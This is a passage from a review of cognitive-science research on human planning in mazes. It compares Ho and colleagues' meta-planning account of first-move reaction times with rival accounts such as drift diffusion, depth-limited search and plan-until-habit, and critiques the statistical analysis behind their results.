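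People seem to save effort by planning fewer steps ahead. In one task that Kuperwajs and colleagues describe, people traced the most rewarding path through a lattice of disks scrolling down a touchscreen. They preferred to look less far ahead or recalculate less often rather than evaluate the disks less precisely.

People also skip branches. In the task behind *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, people moved through a sequence of states, and on half the trials they had to choose the entire sequence before making any move. A model that evaluated every sequence to the end gave the higher value to the action people took 77% of the time. But the best sequences could require a large loss on the way to a gain, and Kuperwajs and colleagues report that people pruned unpromising branches instead of following them to the end. If people stop whenever they imagine a large loss, how much they think depends on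 the structure of the task, and they don't judge whether further thought would be worthwhile. We can tell this reflex from meta-planning by checking whether people prune a branch even when it matters for the first move and takes little effort to explore.

### Weak evidence instead of long search

Evidence accumulation models attribute a long pause to weak evidence. The best known is the drift diffusion model, which Krajbich (2026) describes in *The Drift Diffusion Model* as an account of decisions between two options based on noisy pieces of information. A running total of the evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at an average rate v, while noise of variance s² per second pushes it up and down. The person responds when the total reaches +a, choosing the better option, or −a, choosing the worse one.

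The mean decision time follows from a short argument. If the total stops after T seconds on average, its average position at that point is vT. The total stops at +a with probability p and at −a otherwise, so its average position is also a(2p − 1), which makes T equal to a(2p − 1)/v. For this process p = 1/(1 + exp(−2av/s²)), and substituting it gives the formula that Holmes and colleagues (2005) present in *Optimal Decisions*:

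mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av/s²)

With a and s both equal to 1, a drift of 2 gives a mean time of 0.48 seconds, and the person chooses correctly 98% of the time. A drift of 0.5 gives a mean of 0.92 seconds and 73% correct choices. The mean time nearly doubles, although the person looks no further ahead and follows the same rule. If the two options are exactly equal, the drift is zero and the mean time is at its maximum, 1 second.

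The drift diffusion model has good support in simple choices. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, by Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, analyzes six models of choices between two options and shows that five reduce to drift diffusion, the most accurate procedure for a given speed. Woodford (2014), in *An Optimizing Neuroeconomic Model of Discrete Choice*, reviews evidence from the brain. Monkeys watched a cloud of dots, some of which moved in the same direction, and earned juice for reporting that direction with an eye movement. As they watched, the firing rate of certain neurons in the parietal cortex rose, and it rose more quickly when more dots moved together. The monkeys responded when the rate reached a level that did not depend on how many dots moved together.

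A cloud of moving dots supplies a stream of noisy evidence, but a maze stands still, so the noise would have to come from the person's own thinking. The evidence-accumulation model may still apply to mazes, since it also describes choices between foods that stay still on a screen. But it is unclear what the samples of evidence would be in a maze. If each sample is an imagined route, the model is a theory of planning as well as a rival to one.

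The accumulation account differs most clearly from meta-planning on mazes with two equally short routes that start in different directions. Under the accumulation account, these mazes should produce the longest pauses, even though they require less planning than an equally hard maze with one best route.

### Accumulators in a decision tree

Alec Solway and Matthew Botvinick extended evidence accumulation to decision trees in 2015. They compared 14 models of two-step choices. In the model that fitted best, each complete path through the tree has its own running total, which grows in proportion to the rewards along the path. A person makes the first choice when the highest total exceeds the second highest by a threshold, and the totals keep growing until the person makes the second choice.

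Suppose going left earns 1 point and then offers a choice between 3 and −2, while going right earns 2 points and then offers a choice between 0 and 1. The four paths are worth 4, −1, 2 and 3. The running total for the best left path has to get far enough ahead of the total for the best right path, which takes a while because the two differ by only 1 point. By then, its lead over the other left path, which is worth 5 points less, is about five times as large, so the second choice is nearly immediate. An observer who saw a long pause followed by fast moves might conclude that the person had chosen to plan everything at the start, when the person had only waited for one total to get far enough ahead.

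An anonymous conference submission, *Joint Modeling of Choices and Response Times in Multi-stage Decisions*, repeated this test on 45 new participants and found that the result depends on how the models are fitted. The participants moved between shapes worth −4 to 4 points, which the researchers arranged in a circle so that distance on the screen did not show which shapes were connected. When the researchers fitted the models to average accuracy and average times, as Solway and Botvinick had, the path model again fit best. When they fitted each person's full distribution of times, the best model was a greedy one, in which people compare only the rewards available on the next move.

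The path model fit the average times well partly by producing a spike of near-instant responses that people did not show. When its parameters were fitted to average times, 58% of its second choices came within 50 milliseconds of the earliest possible moment. Fitting the full distribution reduced this to 25%. The greedy model did not reproduce the second-step times well either, so this isn't strong evidence that people ignored the future. But it does mean that the best-known reaction-time evidence for parallel look-ahead is weaker than it seemed.

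Planning can also take time because a network of neurons has to settle. Friedrich and Lengyel (2016), in *Goal-Directed Decision Making with Spiking Neurons*, simulated a network with one neuron for each pair of a state and an action. Excitatory connections carry value from later states to earlier ones, and neurons for rival actions in the same state inhibit each other. How fast the worse action's activity fades depends on how far its value falls below the state's current value, so choices between actions of similar value should take longer to settle. The network solves multi-step tasks within a second, and its decision times match those of people in several tasks, though it has no component that decides how much to plan.

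A slow start can occur even when people treat each step as a separate decision. In *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model*, Nguyen, Josić and Kilpatrick (2018) studied an ideal observer who makes a series of decisions whose correct answers tend to repeat. With a drift of 1, a noise variance of 2 and thresholds at ±2, the first decision takes 1.52 time units on average and is right 88% of the time. If the correct answer repeats nine times in ten, the observer can start the second decision with accumulated evidence already at 1.42 in the direction of the first answer. The second decision then takes an average of 0.66 units, with the same accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues also show that, in a series of limited length, the observer earns the most per unit of time by deliberating longer on early decisions and answering faster towards the end.

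A maze partly has this structure, because what a person learns about the walls at one junction often helps at the next. A long first pause and short later ones would then reflect evidence carried forward. A maze with a hard junction near the goal that doesn't affect the first move could distinguish this account from meta-planning, which predicts that people will stop there to do the planning they put off. If people are instead carrying evidence forward, what they learned earlier wouldn't help much at that junction, but they should be no slower than if they met it on its own.

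There is little experimental evidence that people deliberately start slowly. In *Confidence Is the Bridge between Multi-stage Decisions*, participants knew whether they would make one decision or two. Two participants responded 90 and 60 milliseconds faster when they had only one decision to make than on the first of two, with no reliable difference in accuracy. In a drift diffusion model, the difference came from small changes in drift and in the time for perceiving and moving rather than from higher thresholds, so these participants don't seem to have followed the optimal policy.

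### When to stop thinking

The thresholds in the drift diffusion model stay fixed, which is optimal only if the person knows in advance how large the difference between the options is. In *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (2018), the economists Drew Fudenberg, Philipp Strack and Tomasz Strzalecki worked out the best strategy for a person who doesn't know this, assuming each second of thought reduces the payoff by the same amount. At each moment the person compares that loss with the value of computation, the expected improvement in the choice from thinking further.

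Suppose the true difference in value between two moves is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and each second of thought gives an estimate of that difference with noise of the same standard deviation. After t seconds, the remaining uncertainty about the difference has a standard deviation of 1/√(1 + t). If the evidence is evenly balanced, learning the true difference would improve the choice by an average of about 0.4 times that number, which is 0.40 points at the start, 0.20 after three seconds and 0.10 after fifteen. A person who has thought for a long time without finding a clear winner has learned that the two moves are probably about equally good, so they have less to gain by continuing and should settle for weaker evidence as time passes.

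So slow choices are right less often than fast ones. With fixed thresholds, someone who faces the same problem repeatedly is as accurate on slow choices as on fast ones. Researchers have to compare repetitions of the same problem to see the difference, because when easy and hard problems are mixed, the slow answers come mostly from the hard ones. At the drifts of 2 and 0.5 above, even a person with fixed thresholds would make most of their errors on the slower trials.

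In both optimal stopping and meta-planning, a person weighs the benefit of thinking against the time and effort it takes. In optimal stopping, the decision depends on how the evidence turns out, so it can't be made before the thinking starts. Ho and colleagues instead calculate the right amount of planning from the layout. If someone sees the same maze several times and pauses longer on some occasions, their routes on those occasions should be better if they paused to put more effort into the plan, and worse if they paused because no route stood out.

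Woodford also starts from a limit on information processing, but applies it to a single choice between two options. The resulting process closely resembles drift diffusion. Woodford reports that it fits data on food choices and their reaction times better than either the drift diffusion model or a less restricted information model.

An information cost does not by itself imply fast close calls. In Woodford's model, the person has to find out which option is better, which is difficult when the options are similar. The two theories' predictions for close calls differ because the partial-plan theory counts the information in the plan but not the effort of discovering it.

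### Stored values in place of deep search

People who have met a situation many times don't need to think it through. In the plan-until-habit model, a person simulates the next few steps and then uses a stored value, learned from past experience, for everything after them. For a search three steps deep the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q_habit(s′, a′)

where the r's are the rewards the person foresees and Q_habit is the stored value of the best action a′ in the last state they simulate, s′. A person adjusts the stored value after each choice by moving it part of the way towards the result. At depth zero the person acts entirely from habit, and at sufficient depth the person plans everything.

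Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues tested this model on 30 people in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* (2016). On each trial a person made two choices in a row and reached one of four final states, one of which held a point. Each choice led to its usual result 70% of the time and to a rarer one 30%. The point stayed in the same place for about five trials and then moved.

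Rare results show how far ahead people look. Suppose a person's first choice has its usual result, their second has a rare result, and they get the point. Someone who plans to the end knows that the other first choice is more likely to lead back to that final state, so they switch. Someone who looks one step ahead and then relies on stored values knows only that the intermediate state turned out well, so they repeat the first choice. Someone acting purely from habit repeats the first choice after any reward.

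Half the participants had two seconds for each response and the other half had 700 milliseconds. In their first choices, both groups showed a mixture of full planning and plan-until-habit, and neither acted purely from habit. The group with less time relied more on stored values. In the second choice, where only one step remained, the weight on habit was 0.59 in the 700-millisecond group and 0.37 in the two-second group. These numbers are rough, with 15 people in each group, but the difference is in the direction the model predicts.

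The experimenters set the time limits and measured choices, so the experiment shows that less time leads to shallower planning. This is a safer inference than taking a long pause as evidence of deep planning. The experiment doesn't show how long people would have taken without a limit. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, models of habit and planning generally "model choices and not response times", and researchers infer their speed from the steps involved. Schwöbel, Marković and colleagues (2024), in *Joint modeling of choices and reaction times*, fill part of this gap by adding a sampling procedure to a model of planning, so that uncertainty during planning affects the predicted response times.

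The natural prediction is that pauses are long when a person lacks reliable stored values and has to search further. A version of the model in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* expands a branch only if the result might change the choice by enough to be worth the time. As stored values become more accurate, there is less to learn from searching, so an experienced person builds a shallower tree and spends less time planning. Because the person decides how much to plan, this version is a form of meta-planning and not purely a rival. But the amount of planning depends on what the person has learned, whereas Ho and colleagues' planning cost is the same the first time someone sees a maze as the fiftieth.

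One could test this by letting people practise a maze and then moving a wall far from the start so that the best first move changes. People who rely on stored values should set off as quickly as before, in the wrong direction, while people who plan from the current layout should take longer to start. In Ho and colleagues' experiment the layout kept changing, so stored values for particular squares were of little use, but a habit of heading up and left could still have taken the place of deep search.

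### Preparing the movement

Some of the pause may go into getting the hand ready. In 1960 Franklin Henry and Donald Rogers reported that people took about a fifth longer to react to a signal when they had to make a moderately complicated arm movement than when they only had to lift a finger. A still more complicated movement slowed them slightly further. The participants knew which movement to make before the signal came, so they had nothing to choose. Henry and Rogers proposed that the nervous system has to read out a stored program before a movement can begin, and that longer programs take longer to read.

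Saul Sternberg and colleagues found a similar effect in sequences in 1978. People memorized a short list of words or string of letters and, on a signal, recited or typed it as fast as they could. Each extra item delayed the start by roughly 10 milliseconds. At that rate, preparing 16 key presses would add about 150 milliseconds to the pause before starting a maze, though the true figure is probably lower because people tend to break long sequences into pieces. The delay is small next to a pause of a second or more, but longer routes usually require more planning too, so the effect could be mistaken for a small amount of planning.

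Comparing the small maze with X open to the same maze with X walled off can separate the two. The best route takes the same six key presses in both, so movement preparation predicts equal pauses. Any difference has to come from perceiving the maze or thinking about it.

### How different mechanisms produce the same times

These accounts are hard to separate by fitting them to data, because one mechanism can often reproduce the times that another generates, a problem psychologists call mimicry. Suppose a person's mean decision time is 0.48 seconds in one maze and 0.92 in another. With thresholds at ±1, weaker evidence would produce this difference if the drift fell from 2 to 0.5, as shown above. Keeping the drift at 2 and raising the thresholds to ±1.85, which means the person is being more careful, gives the same 0.92 seconds. If they raised the thresholds because the maze looked difficult,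 that would be a simple kind of meta-planning. The two cases have the same mean times but differ in accuracy, which drops to 73% with the weaker evidence and rises above 99.9% with the higher thresholds.

Looking at the whole distribution of times helps only if researchers restrict their models. Jones and Dzhafarov (2014), in *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time*, proved that two leading types of accumulation model can match any pattern of choices and reaction times exactly if the rate of accumulation may vary from trial to trial in any way. For example, if there is no noise and the total climbs in a straight line to a threshold of 1, a pause of 0.5 seconds requires a rate of 2, and a pause of 0.8 seconds requires a rate of 1.25. Choosing a rate for each trial in this way can reproduce any set of pauses, whatever caused them. Jones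 and Dzhafarov conclude that the models make predictions only because of assumptions that researchers usually treat as technical details, such as that the rates follow a bell curve.

Two replies appeared in the same journal that year. *The falsifiability of actual decision-making models* (2014) accepts the proof but points out that nobody has ever proposed a model with unlimited flexibility, precisely because it could not be falsified. It rejects the conclusion that existing models owe their success to assumptions about distributions. Philip Smith, Roger Ratcliff and Gail McKoon objected that the unfalsifiable models contain hardly any diffusion. In the standard model, reaction times vary mainly because of noise within each trial, whereas in Jones and Dzhafarov's construction nearly all the variation comes from rates that differ between trials.

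The replies are persuasive about simple laboratory choices, where decades of experiments have limited what researchers may assume. Mazes lack that history of experiments, and nobody has established how the drift should depend on the layout of the walls. A researcher who can choose a different drift for each maze therefore has almost the unlimited flexibility described in the proof.

More restricted models can also mimic each other. In a talk listed in MathPsych's *Evidence Accumulation II* (2025), Ratcliff and Smith discussed a model with a single running total and one with a separate total for each option, which predicted behaviour about equally well. *An entropic barriers diffusion theory of decision-making in multiple alternative tasks* represents thinking as a random walk on a grid with obstacles, where the distance to the boundary stands for the depth of the search and the obstacles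 stand for pruned branches. In this model, backtracking out of dead ends during a search is the same process as a running total drifting slowly to its threshold.

An error of this kind can also make people look more strategic than they are. An earlier study had proposed that people lower their decision threshold in response to the value of the options. Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav (2026), in *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice*, argue that fitting the wrong accumulation model can make people appear to do this. Planning cost could likewise predict reaction times in mazes only because the statistical model lacks a good measure of something simpler.

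The safest way to compare the accounts is to look for changes to a maze that make their predictions differ. The meta-planning account of Ho and colleagues predicts a long pause when details far ahead affect which next move is best.

| Account | What makes a pause long | Observation that would separate it from meta-planning |
|---|---|---|
| A* search | Many squares to examine | A longer dead end that points towards the goal lengthens the pause |
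| Depth-limited search | Many open squares near the person | Distant walls never affect the pause, and errors rise when a distant wall is decisive |
| Pruning | Few branches that begin with a large loss | People skip such branches even when exploring them would clearly pay |
| Evidence accumulation | The best options are close in value | Two equally good first moves produce the longest pauses |
| Accumulation over whole paths | The best two paths are close in value | Pauses grow as the two best routes become equal, even when either will do |
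| Evidence carried forward | The decision comes early in a series | A hard junction late in the maze produces no extra pause for postponed planning |
| Optimal stopping | The evidence stays balanced | On repetitions of one maze, slower starts lead to worse routes |
| Information-constrained choice | The person needs more information to tell the options apart | Close calls take longer even though either option would do |
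| Plan-until-habit | The person lacks reliable stored values | After practice, people set off just as quickly when a distant wall has moved, and go the wrong way |
| Movement preparation | The person has a long sequence of key presses to prepare | The pause stays the same when the walls change but the key presses do not |

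## Time before the first move in a maze

Ho and colleagues compared how well planning cost and seven other measures of maze difficulty predicted how long people waited before moving. They recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and paid each a dollar plus up to another dollar in bonuses over the 50 mazes.

After excluding outliers, Ho and colleagues had 2,373 first-move times, compared with the 2,400 that 48 people with complete data would have produced. Two participants had a lot of missing data.

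Ho and colleagues generated 2,000 mazes at random, calculated the planning cost at the start of each, and picked 50 that covered a range of costs.

### Eight measures of a maze

Two of the rival measures are the length of the best route in moves and the average number of turns along it. Two more count the work a standard algorithm does. One is the number of squares that A* explores before it finds a shortest route. The other is the number of sweeps that value iteration makes through the maze, updating each square's value from its neighbours, before the values stop changing. The reward at the goal spreads by one square per sweep, so the number of sweeps roughly matches the distance from the goal to the farthest open square.

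The remaining three measures describe only the first move. Two are entropies, which measure how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the four moves, from 0 when one move is certain to 1.39 nats when all four are equally likely. The softmax entropy uses the true value of each move, and the soft-Bellman entropy assumes that the person will also choose imprecisely at every later square. The last measure comes from the theory of Ortega, Braun, Dyer and colleagues and is the information needed for the first move.

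Reaction times have a long tail of slow responses, so Ho and colleagues analysed their logarithms. They fitted a mixed-effects regression, which estimates the effects of the maze measures and the differences between people at the same time:

log T = b₀ + u + v·n + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₈x₈ + error

T is one first-move time, n is the number of the round, and the x's are the eight measures of the maze. Each person has their own u, which allows for people who are generally fast or slow, and their own v, which allows for people who speed up or slow down over the 50 rounds. The b's are the same for everyone.

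Ho and colleagues then used a likelihood-ratio test on each measure. They fitted the regression with all eight measures, then again without the one being tested, and compared how probable the observed times were under each version. The test statistic is twice the difference between the logarithms of those two probabilities. For a measure with no real effect, it averages about 1 and exceeds 3.84 one time in twenty.

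| Measure | Test statistic | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Planning cost | 37.71 | 0.15 |
| Value-iteration sweeps | 24.12 | 0.01 |
| A* squares | 18.60 | 0.00 |
| Length of the best route | 14.06 | −0.02 |
| Turns | 13.93 | 0.02 |
| Soft-Bellman entropy | 10.38 | −0.67 |
| Softmax entropy | 1.50 (not significant) | 0.32 |
| Information in the first step | 0.82 (not significant) | 0.00 |

If Ho and colleagues used natural logarithms and measured planning cost in nats, the coefficient of 0.15 means that each extra nat is associated with a pause about 16% longer. Each coefficient depends on the units of its measure, so the −0.67 for soft-Bellman entropy does not show that it is a stronger predictor than planning cost.

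A statistic of 37.71 means that the observed times are about 150 million times as probable with planning cost in the regression as without it. Averaged over the 2,373 observations, planning cost makes each one less than 1% more probable. Dropping planning cost increases the unexplained variation in individual times by only about 1.6%. For A*, the increase is about 0.8%. The effect of planning cost is statistically reliable but small compared with everything else that affects how long people pause.

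### Why A* fails alone and still counts in the regression

Ho and colleagues also averaged the log times for each maze and plotted the 50 averages against one measure at a time. Planning cost explained 12% of the variation between mazes, while A* explained 0.3%, which is no better than chance. With only 50 mazes, the 12% is uncertain (95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 32%). Each average comes from about 47 people, so some of the variation is noise that even a perfect theory could not explain.

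A* probably does so badly because the number of squares it examines has little to do with how hard a person finds the maze. In an empty grid, every square lies on some shortest route from corner to corner, so every square has the same total of 16. Depending on how it breaks ties, A* may examine all 81 of them. A person has nothing to work out, since every move up or left is on a shortest route. In a maze with one winding corridor, A* examines only the corridor. The A* count can therefore be highest in the easiest mazes, whereas planning cost is low in an open grid.

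A* still improves the prediction in the joint regression because its coefficient there describes mazes that are alike on the other seven measures. A measure that is useless alone can correct the errors of another one, which statisticians call suppression. On the 50 averages, A* alone has a correlation of about +0.05 with the pause. If A* and planning cost had a correlation of 0.5 across the mazes, adding A* to a regression with planning cost would give A* a standardized coefficient of −0.16 and raise the variation explained from 12% to about 14%. In the actual results, the coefficient for A* rounds to zero, so its sign and size are unclear. Even a coefficient just under 0.005 per square would change the pause by about a fifth over 40 squares.

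The negative coefficient on route length probably has a similar cause. When the start is the open square farthest from the goal, the number of value-iteration sweeps and the length of the best route are almost equal. When two predictors differ so little, a regression often gives them coefficients of opposite sign. The negative coefficient therefore doesn't show that people pause less before longer routes. In *Eye movements reveal spatiotemporal dynamics of visually-informed planning in navigation*, Zhu, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2022) found that the time before moving in virtual-reality arenas rose with both the length of the route and the number of turns.

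The choice of mazes also affects the comparison between 12% and 0.3%. A measure explains more variation when it varies more, and Ho and colleagues picked mazes so that planning cost would vary. If its spread had been half as large and its effect per nat the same, it would have explained about 3%. The mazes were not chosen to vary the other measures. This selection is a sensible way to test whether planning cost matters at all, and it doesn't bias the estimated effect per nat, but it is a poor way to find out which measure matters most. That would take some mazes with high planning cost and low values on the other measures, and some with the reverse.

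However, Ho and colleagues used the same reward, step cost, discount and λ as in the Four Rooms simulation, so the 12% cannot come from tuning the theory to the data. If participants weighed planning differently, a better-chosen λ might predict their times more accurately. But the rivals' settings were fixed too, and some were poor choices.

### Fifty mazes or 2,373 times

A more serious flaw is that the regression allows for differences between people but not for differences between mazes that the eight measures miss. Suppose one maze has a confusing wall beside the start, so the 47 or so people who see it all pause longer. If that maze also has a high planning cost, the regression counts each long pause as separate evidence that planning cost lengthens pauses.

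Researchers usually handle this by including a random factor for items, in this case mazes. *To transform or not to transform* explains that this also lets them generalize beyond the items they sampled. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* reports that standardized effects in brain-imaging studies often shrank by half or more when the analysis allowed for variation between stimuli. Ho and colleagues included a random intercept for each maze in their second experiment.

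Accounting for unexplained differences between mazes would shrink the test statistics in the first experiment. With 47 people per maze, they would shrink by a factor of about 1 + 46r, where r is the share of the remaining variation due to those differences. At a share of 5%, the statistic for planning cost falls from 37.71 to about 11, which is still highly significant. At 20% it falls to 3.7, just below the usual significance threshold. Soft-Bellman entropy would drop below the threshold at a share of only 4%, and value-iteration sweeps at 11%. Planning cost is therefore the measure most likely to remain significant, but the published results don't show whether it would.

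The simpler analysis of the 50 averages avoids this problem because it counts each maze once, and planning cost is still significant there at the 5% level. However, it doesn't control for the rivals. The joint regression does, but it ignores the leftover differences between mazes. Supporting the claim requires an analysis that controls for the rivals and accounts for these differences.

### Does the pause measure planning?

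Ho and colleagues reason that if people only planned their actions, the seven rivals would be enough to predict first-move times. Adding planning cost improves the prediction, so they conclude that people must also plan their information processing. Even if the statistics are right, this reasoning assumes, among other things, that the first pause reflects how much people plan at the start.

The terms for each person and each round account for much of the time due to perception, movement and habit, since a stiff hand or a settled rhythm affects all mazes alike. Anything that differs from maze to maze remains a concern.

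The payment may also have weakened the link. Participants earned two cents for reaching the goal by any route, so a wrong turn lost them only time, whereas the theory's version of the task penalises every step. If a key press takes 0.2 seconds, a two-move detour takes 0.4 seconds, and someone who wants to finish quickly has no reason to think for another second to avoid it. Such a person should set off early and think on the way, in hard mazes as well as easy ones.

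People also start sooner when they have already thought about the route. In *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (2025), people in grid worlds responded faster when they could reuse part of a path they had learned earlier. Algorithms that plan only once a choice is presented do not predict this, because their planning time depends only on the path's length. Ho and colleagues gave people a new layout each time, so reuse probably played a small part, but it could partly explain why people got faster over the rounds.

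Ho and colleagues assume that the logarithm of the time before the first move rises linearly with planning cost. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead extends Hick's law, in which the time itself rises linearly with the information in the choice, to tasks with many states. It measures that information relative to the agent's average behaviour, not relative to random choice, and its results so far come from simulations. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) found that people's choices fit best with a mental cost that rises with the square of a policy's complexity. If that holds for mazes, the optimal partial plans would change, because heavy planning at one moment would be worse than the same amount spread out. Ho and colleagues' planning cost would then measure the right quantity slightly inaccurately, which would weaken its correlation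 with the time before the first move.

### Missing rivals

The more doubtful assumption is that the seven rivals cover the other ways a maze could make people pause. Three of them (route length, A* and value iteration) assume that a person works out at least one complete route. None of the seven describes depth-limited search, which Ho and colleagues mention in their review of planning methods but leave out of the comparison, even though a fixed depth is the most obvious alternative to choosing how far to look. They could easily have added a count of the open squares within three or four moves of the start. An optimal partial plan concentrates its planning near the start, so this count could well correlate with planning cost.

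The list also lacks a good measure of how close the first moves are in value. The two entropies come nearest, but at least one of them, the softmax entropy, hardly distinguishes a perfect tie from no choice at all. In the lower right corner, pressing right or down runs into the edge of the grid. If that leaves the circle where it is and uses up a step, the pointless move is worth only about 0.9 points less than the best one, because the person can still set off on the next step. With a best route of 16 moves and the inverse temperature of 1 that Ho and colleagues used, the softmax entropy is 1.29 nats when up and left are equally good and 1.28 when a wall blocks one of them.

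The information in the first step has the same kind of weakness. With a penalty of 0.01 points per nat, nearly all the probability goes to the direction that starts the shorter route, so the measure is 1.39 nats in every maze with a single best first direction. These are the two rival measures that failed to reach significance, and neither was likely to reach it.

People do seem to pause longer before moving in a maze when the options are closely matched. In *A weighted constraint satisfaction approach to human goal-directed decision making*, people started sooner when the best route was four moves shorter than the alternative than when it was two moves shorter. They took even longer to start when the layout near the start favoured one route and the layout near the goal favoured the other. The paper fits these pauses with a drift diffusion model. The soft-Bellman coefficient in Ho and colleagues'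 results has the opposite sign, meaning that pauses were shorter when the first moves were more evenly balanced. But the sign of one coefficient among eight related ones is weak evidence, as the case of route length shows.

A maze's appearance could also account for part of the result. In *Effects of maze appearance on maze solving*, Semizer, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people whether a path connected two corners of a small maze. They changed how the mazes were drawn but kept the routes the same. People took 0.82 seconds with thin paths and 1.00 seconds with thick ones. In a second experiment, they took 1.12 seconds with wavy walls and 1.02 seconds with straight ones. These differences are about as large as the effect of one nat of planning cost, but planning can't explain them because the routes were identical.

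Ho and colleagues drew all their mazes in the same style, with the same line thickness, but the number and arrangement of the walls varied, and mazes with more walls tend to be more cluttered and also require more planning. The position of the walls may matter too. da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, found that people solved mazes faster, and kept closer to the best route, when the obstacles that mattered lay mostly on one side, left or right. None of the eight measures captures whether the relevant obstacles are on one side.

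*Understanding Humans' Strategies in Maze Solving* (2013) ranked 60 mazes by how long people took and attributed the differences to path length, turns and long blind alleys. Ho and colleagues include path length and turns, but they account for blind alleys only through the A* count, which doesn't separate them from open space. The 2013 times include moving as well as thinking, so blind alleys may have slowed people only because people entered them.

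Adding a rough measure of each of these things would not fully solve the problem. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) used simulations to show that when controls are measured imperfectly, claims that another measure predicts something beyond those controls are often spurious. These errors become more common as the sample grows, approaching 100% in some cases.

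For example, suppose that only clutter affects the pause, and that its correlation with the pause is 0.4. Planning cost and a wall count each have a correlation of 0.7 with clutter, and are otherwise unrelated. In a regression with both measures, planning cost keeps two thirds of the association it had on its own, although it has no effect on the pause. With thousands of reaction times, that association will look highly significant. Search as A* performs it can't explain the planning-cost result in this way, because the A* count had almost no relation to the pause, but something nobody measured could.

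### Did people choose how much to plan?

Even if planning cost predicted the pause better than every reasonable rival, Ho and colleagues would still have to show that people decide how much to plan. Their reasoning can also be used against their own conclusion. If the rivals should be enough to predict the pause when people only plan actions, then planning cost should be enough when people plan their planning. It isn't, because five rivals still improve the prediction. Those five might reflect perception or movement, but planning cost might also reflect something of that kind.

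The experiment is evidence against the view that people work out a full route with something like A* before they press a key. It provides much less evidence about people who plan only as far as they habitually do, or who stop as soon as one direction looks good. In both cases the pause would depend on the layout near the start, which also partly determines how much effort planning takes.

The second experiment in *A weighted constraint satisfaction approach to human goal-directed decision making* comes close to testing the meta-planning prediction that people ignore parts of the maze that don't affect the first move. A hundred people saw the same mazes either alone or as the first part of a larger maze, where they had to pass through a gap to reach a final goal. The position of the final goal made no difference to the best first move. Yet in the larger mazes, the typical pause before moving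 rose from 1.53 to 1.91 seconds, and people chose the best direction 88% of the time rather than 92%. Their first moves were also slightly biased towards the final goal.

The longer pause alone poses little problem for Ho and colleagues' theory, since people had to find the gap and the theory predicts detailed planning at doorways. The influence of the final goal is harder to reconcile with an optimal partial plan, which would leave out everything beyond the gap if it could not change the first move. People who chose more accurately were less affected by the final goal. So people seem to focus on what is relevant, but imperfectly, and some do it much better than others.

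### Other mazes and other measures

The closest thing to a replication is an experiment the group had reported a year earlier. Ho and colleagues showed 40 people a grid with penalty squares on one side, turned and mirrored in eight ways, with six different starting squares. The shortest routes to the goal were equally long from the lower right and lower left corners, but there were 227 from the right and only 27 from the left, because the penalty squares blocked the rest. People took longer to make their first move when they started on the side with the penalties, where they needed a more specific plan. This comparison is cleaner than the one across the 50 mazes in one respect, because the route length is constant. But people lost money on penalty squares, so they may also have paused to make sure they avoided them.

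This result does not hold in every maze. In *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts*, Lancia, Eluchans and colleagues (2023) analysed how people who had trained on a fixed route found their way to landmarks in a virtual maze seen from the inside. Participants waited 1.95 seconds on average before moving, and this time had no detectable relation to the difficulty of planning or to its information cost. Unlike people looking at a maze from above, they had to remember the layout, and they could fall back on a familiar route. These findings suggest that the link between the first pause and planning cost depends on having the whole problem in view.

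The group later used more direct measures. In their 2022 study of simplified mental pictures, Ho and colleagues hid the obstacles in some of the mazes and let people uncover them one at a time by moving the mouse over them. In two experiments, with 167 and 179 participants, they recorded which obstacles people looked at and for how long. This method still uses time as evidence, but links it to particular parts of the maze. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a correlation of 0.65 between the time spent on an obstacle and how aware of it a separate group said they were.

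We can't tell from a record of which obstacles people looked at whether they decided in advance what to look at. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) uses the same hovering data to test a rival model in which people add objects to their mental picture only as they need them.

The group returned to reaction times in *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, with two preregistered online studies of 377 and 294 adults. A model in which people avoid both complicated representations and switching between representations explained both their reaction times and their good and bad choices. The samples were much larger than the 50 people in the maze experiment, and preregistration limits researchers' freedom to choose an analysis afterwards. The result supports the broader idea that people simplify problems to save effort. The studies don't test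 planning cost as the 2020 paper defines it, and they leave open whether people pause later in a maze to do the planning they skipped at the start.

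## Thinking time at later steps

If people plan only part of a route before they set off, they have to plan the rest on the way. Ho and colleagues' theory therefore predicts that people will slow down when they reach the places they left out of their initial planning. Their first maze experiment doesn't test this prediction, because they reported only first-move times. A short pause before the first move could come from someone who has put off thinking about a tangle of passages near the goal, or from someone who will enter it without ever thinking about it. Later times help to distinguish these two cases.

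### When postponed thinking falls due

The fork example that illustrated the theory shows how much they should slow down. When going up is worth 0.5, the person has already given the right move at the left-hand square a probability of about a half (0.14 nats) before choosing. When it is worth only 0.1, they have done no planning for that square. In both cases they go left and have to settle on the right move when they get there.

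How long people should pause at the left-hand square depends on whether they still have their earlier plan. If each new plan starts from the random default, becoming certain of a move there takes 1.39 nats, whatever the person thought about before. If it starts from the old plan, as Ho and colleagues assumed for their second experiment, someone who already gives the right move a probability of a half needs only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while someone who hadn't planned a move for that square still needs 1.39.

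| Information needed for firm choices (nats) | Up is worth 0.5 | Up is worth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| At the fork | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| At the left-hand square, if the earlier plan lasts | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| At the left-hand square, if each plan starts afresh | 1.39 | 1.39 |

So thinking longer at the start shortens a later pause only if people keep their earlier plans. If they plan from scratch each time, they should still slow down at hard squares, but by the same amount whether or not they thought about those squares earlier.

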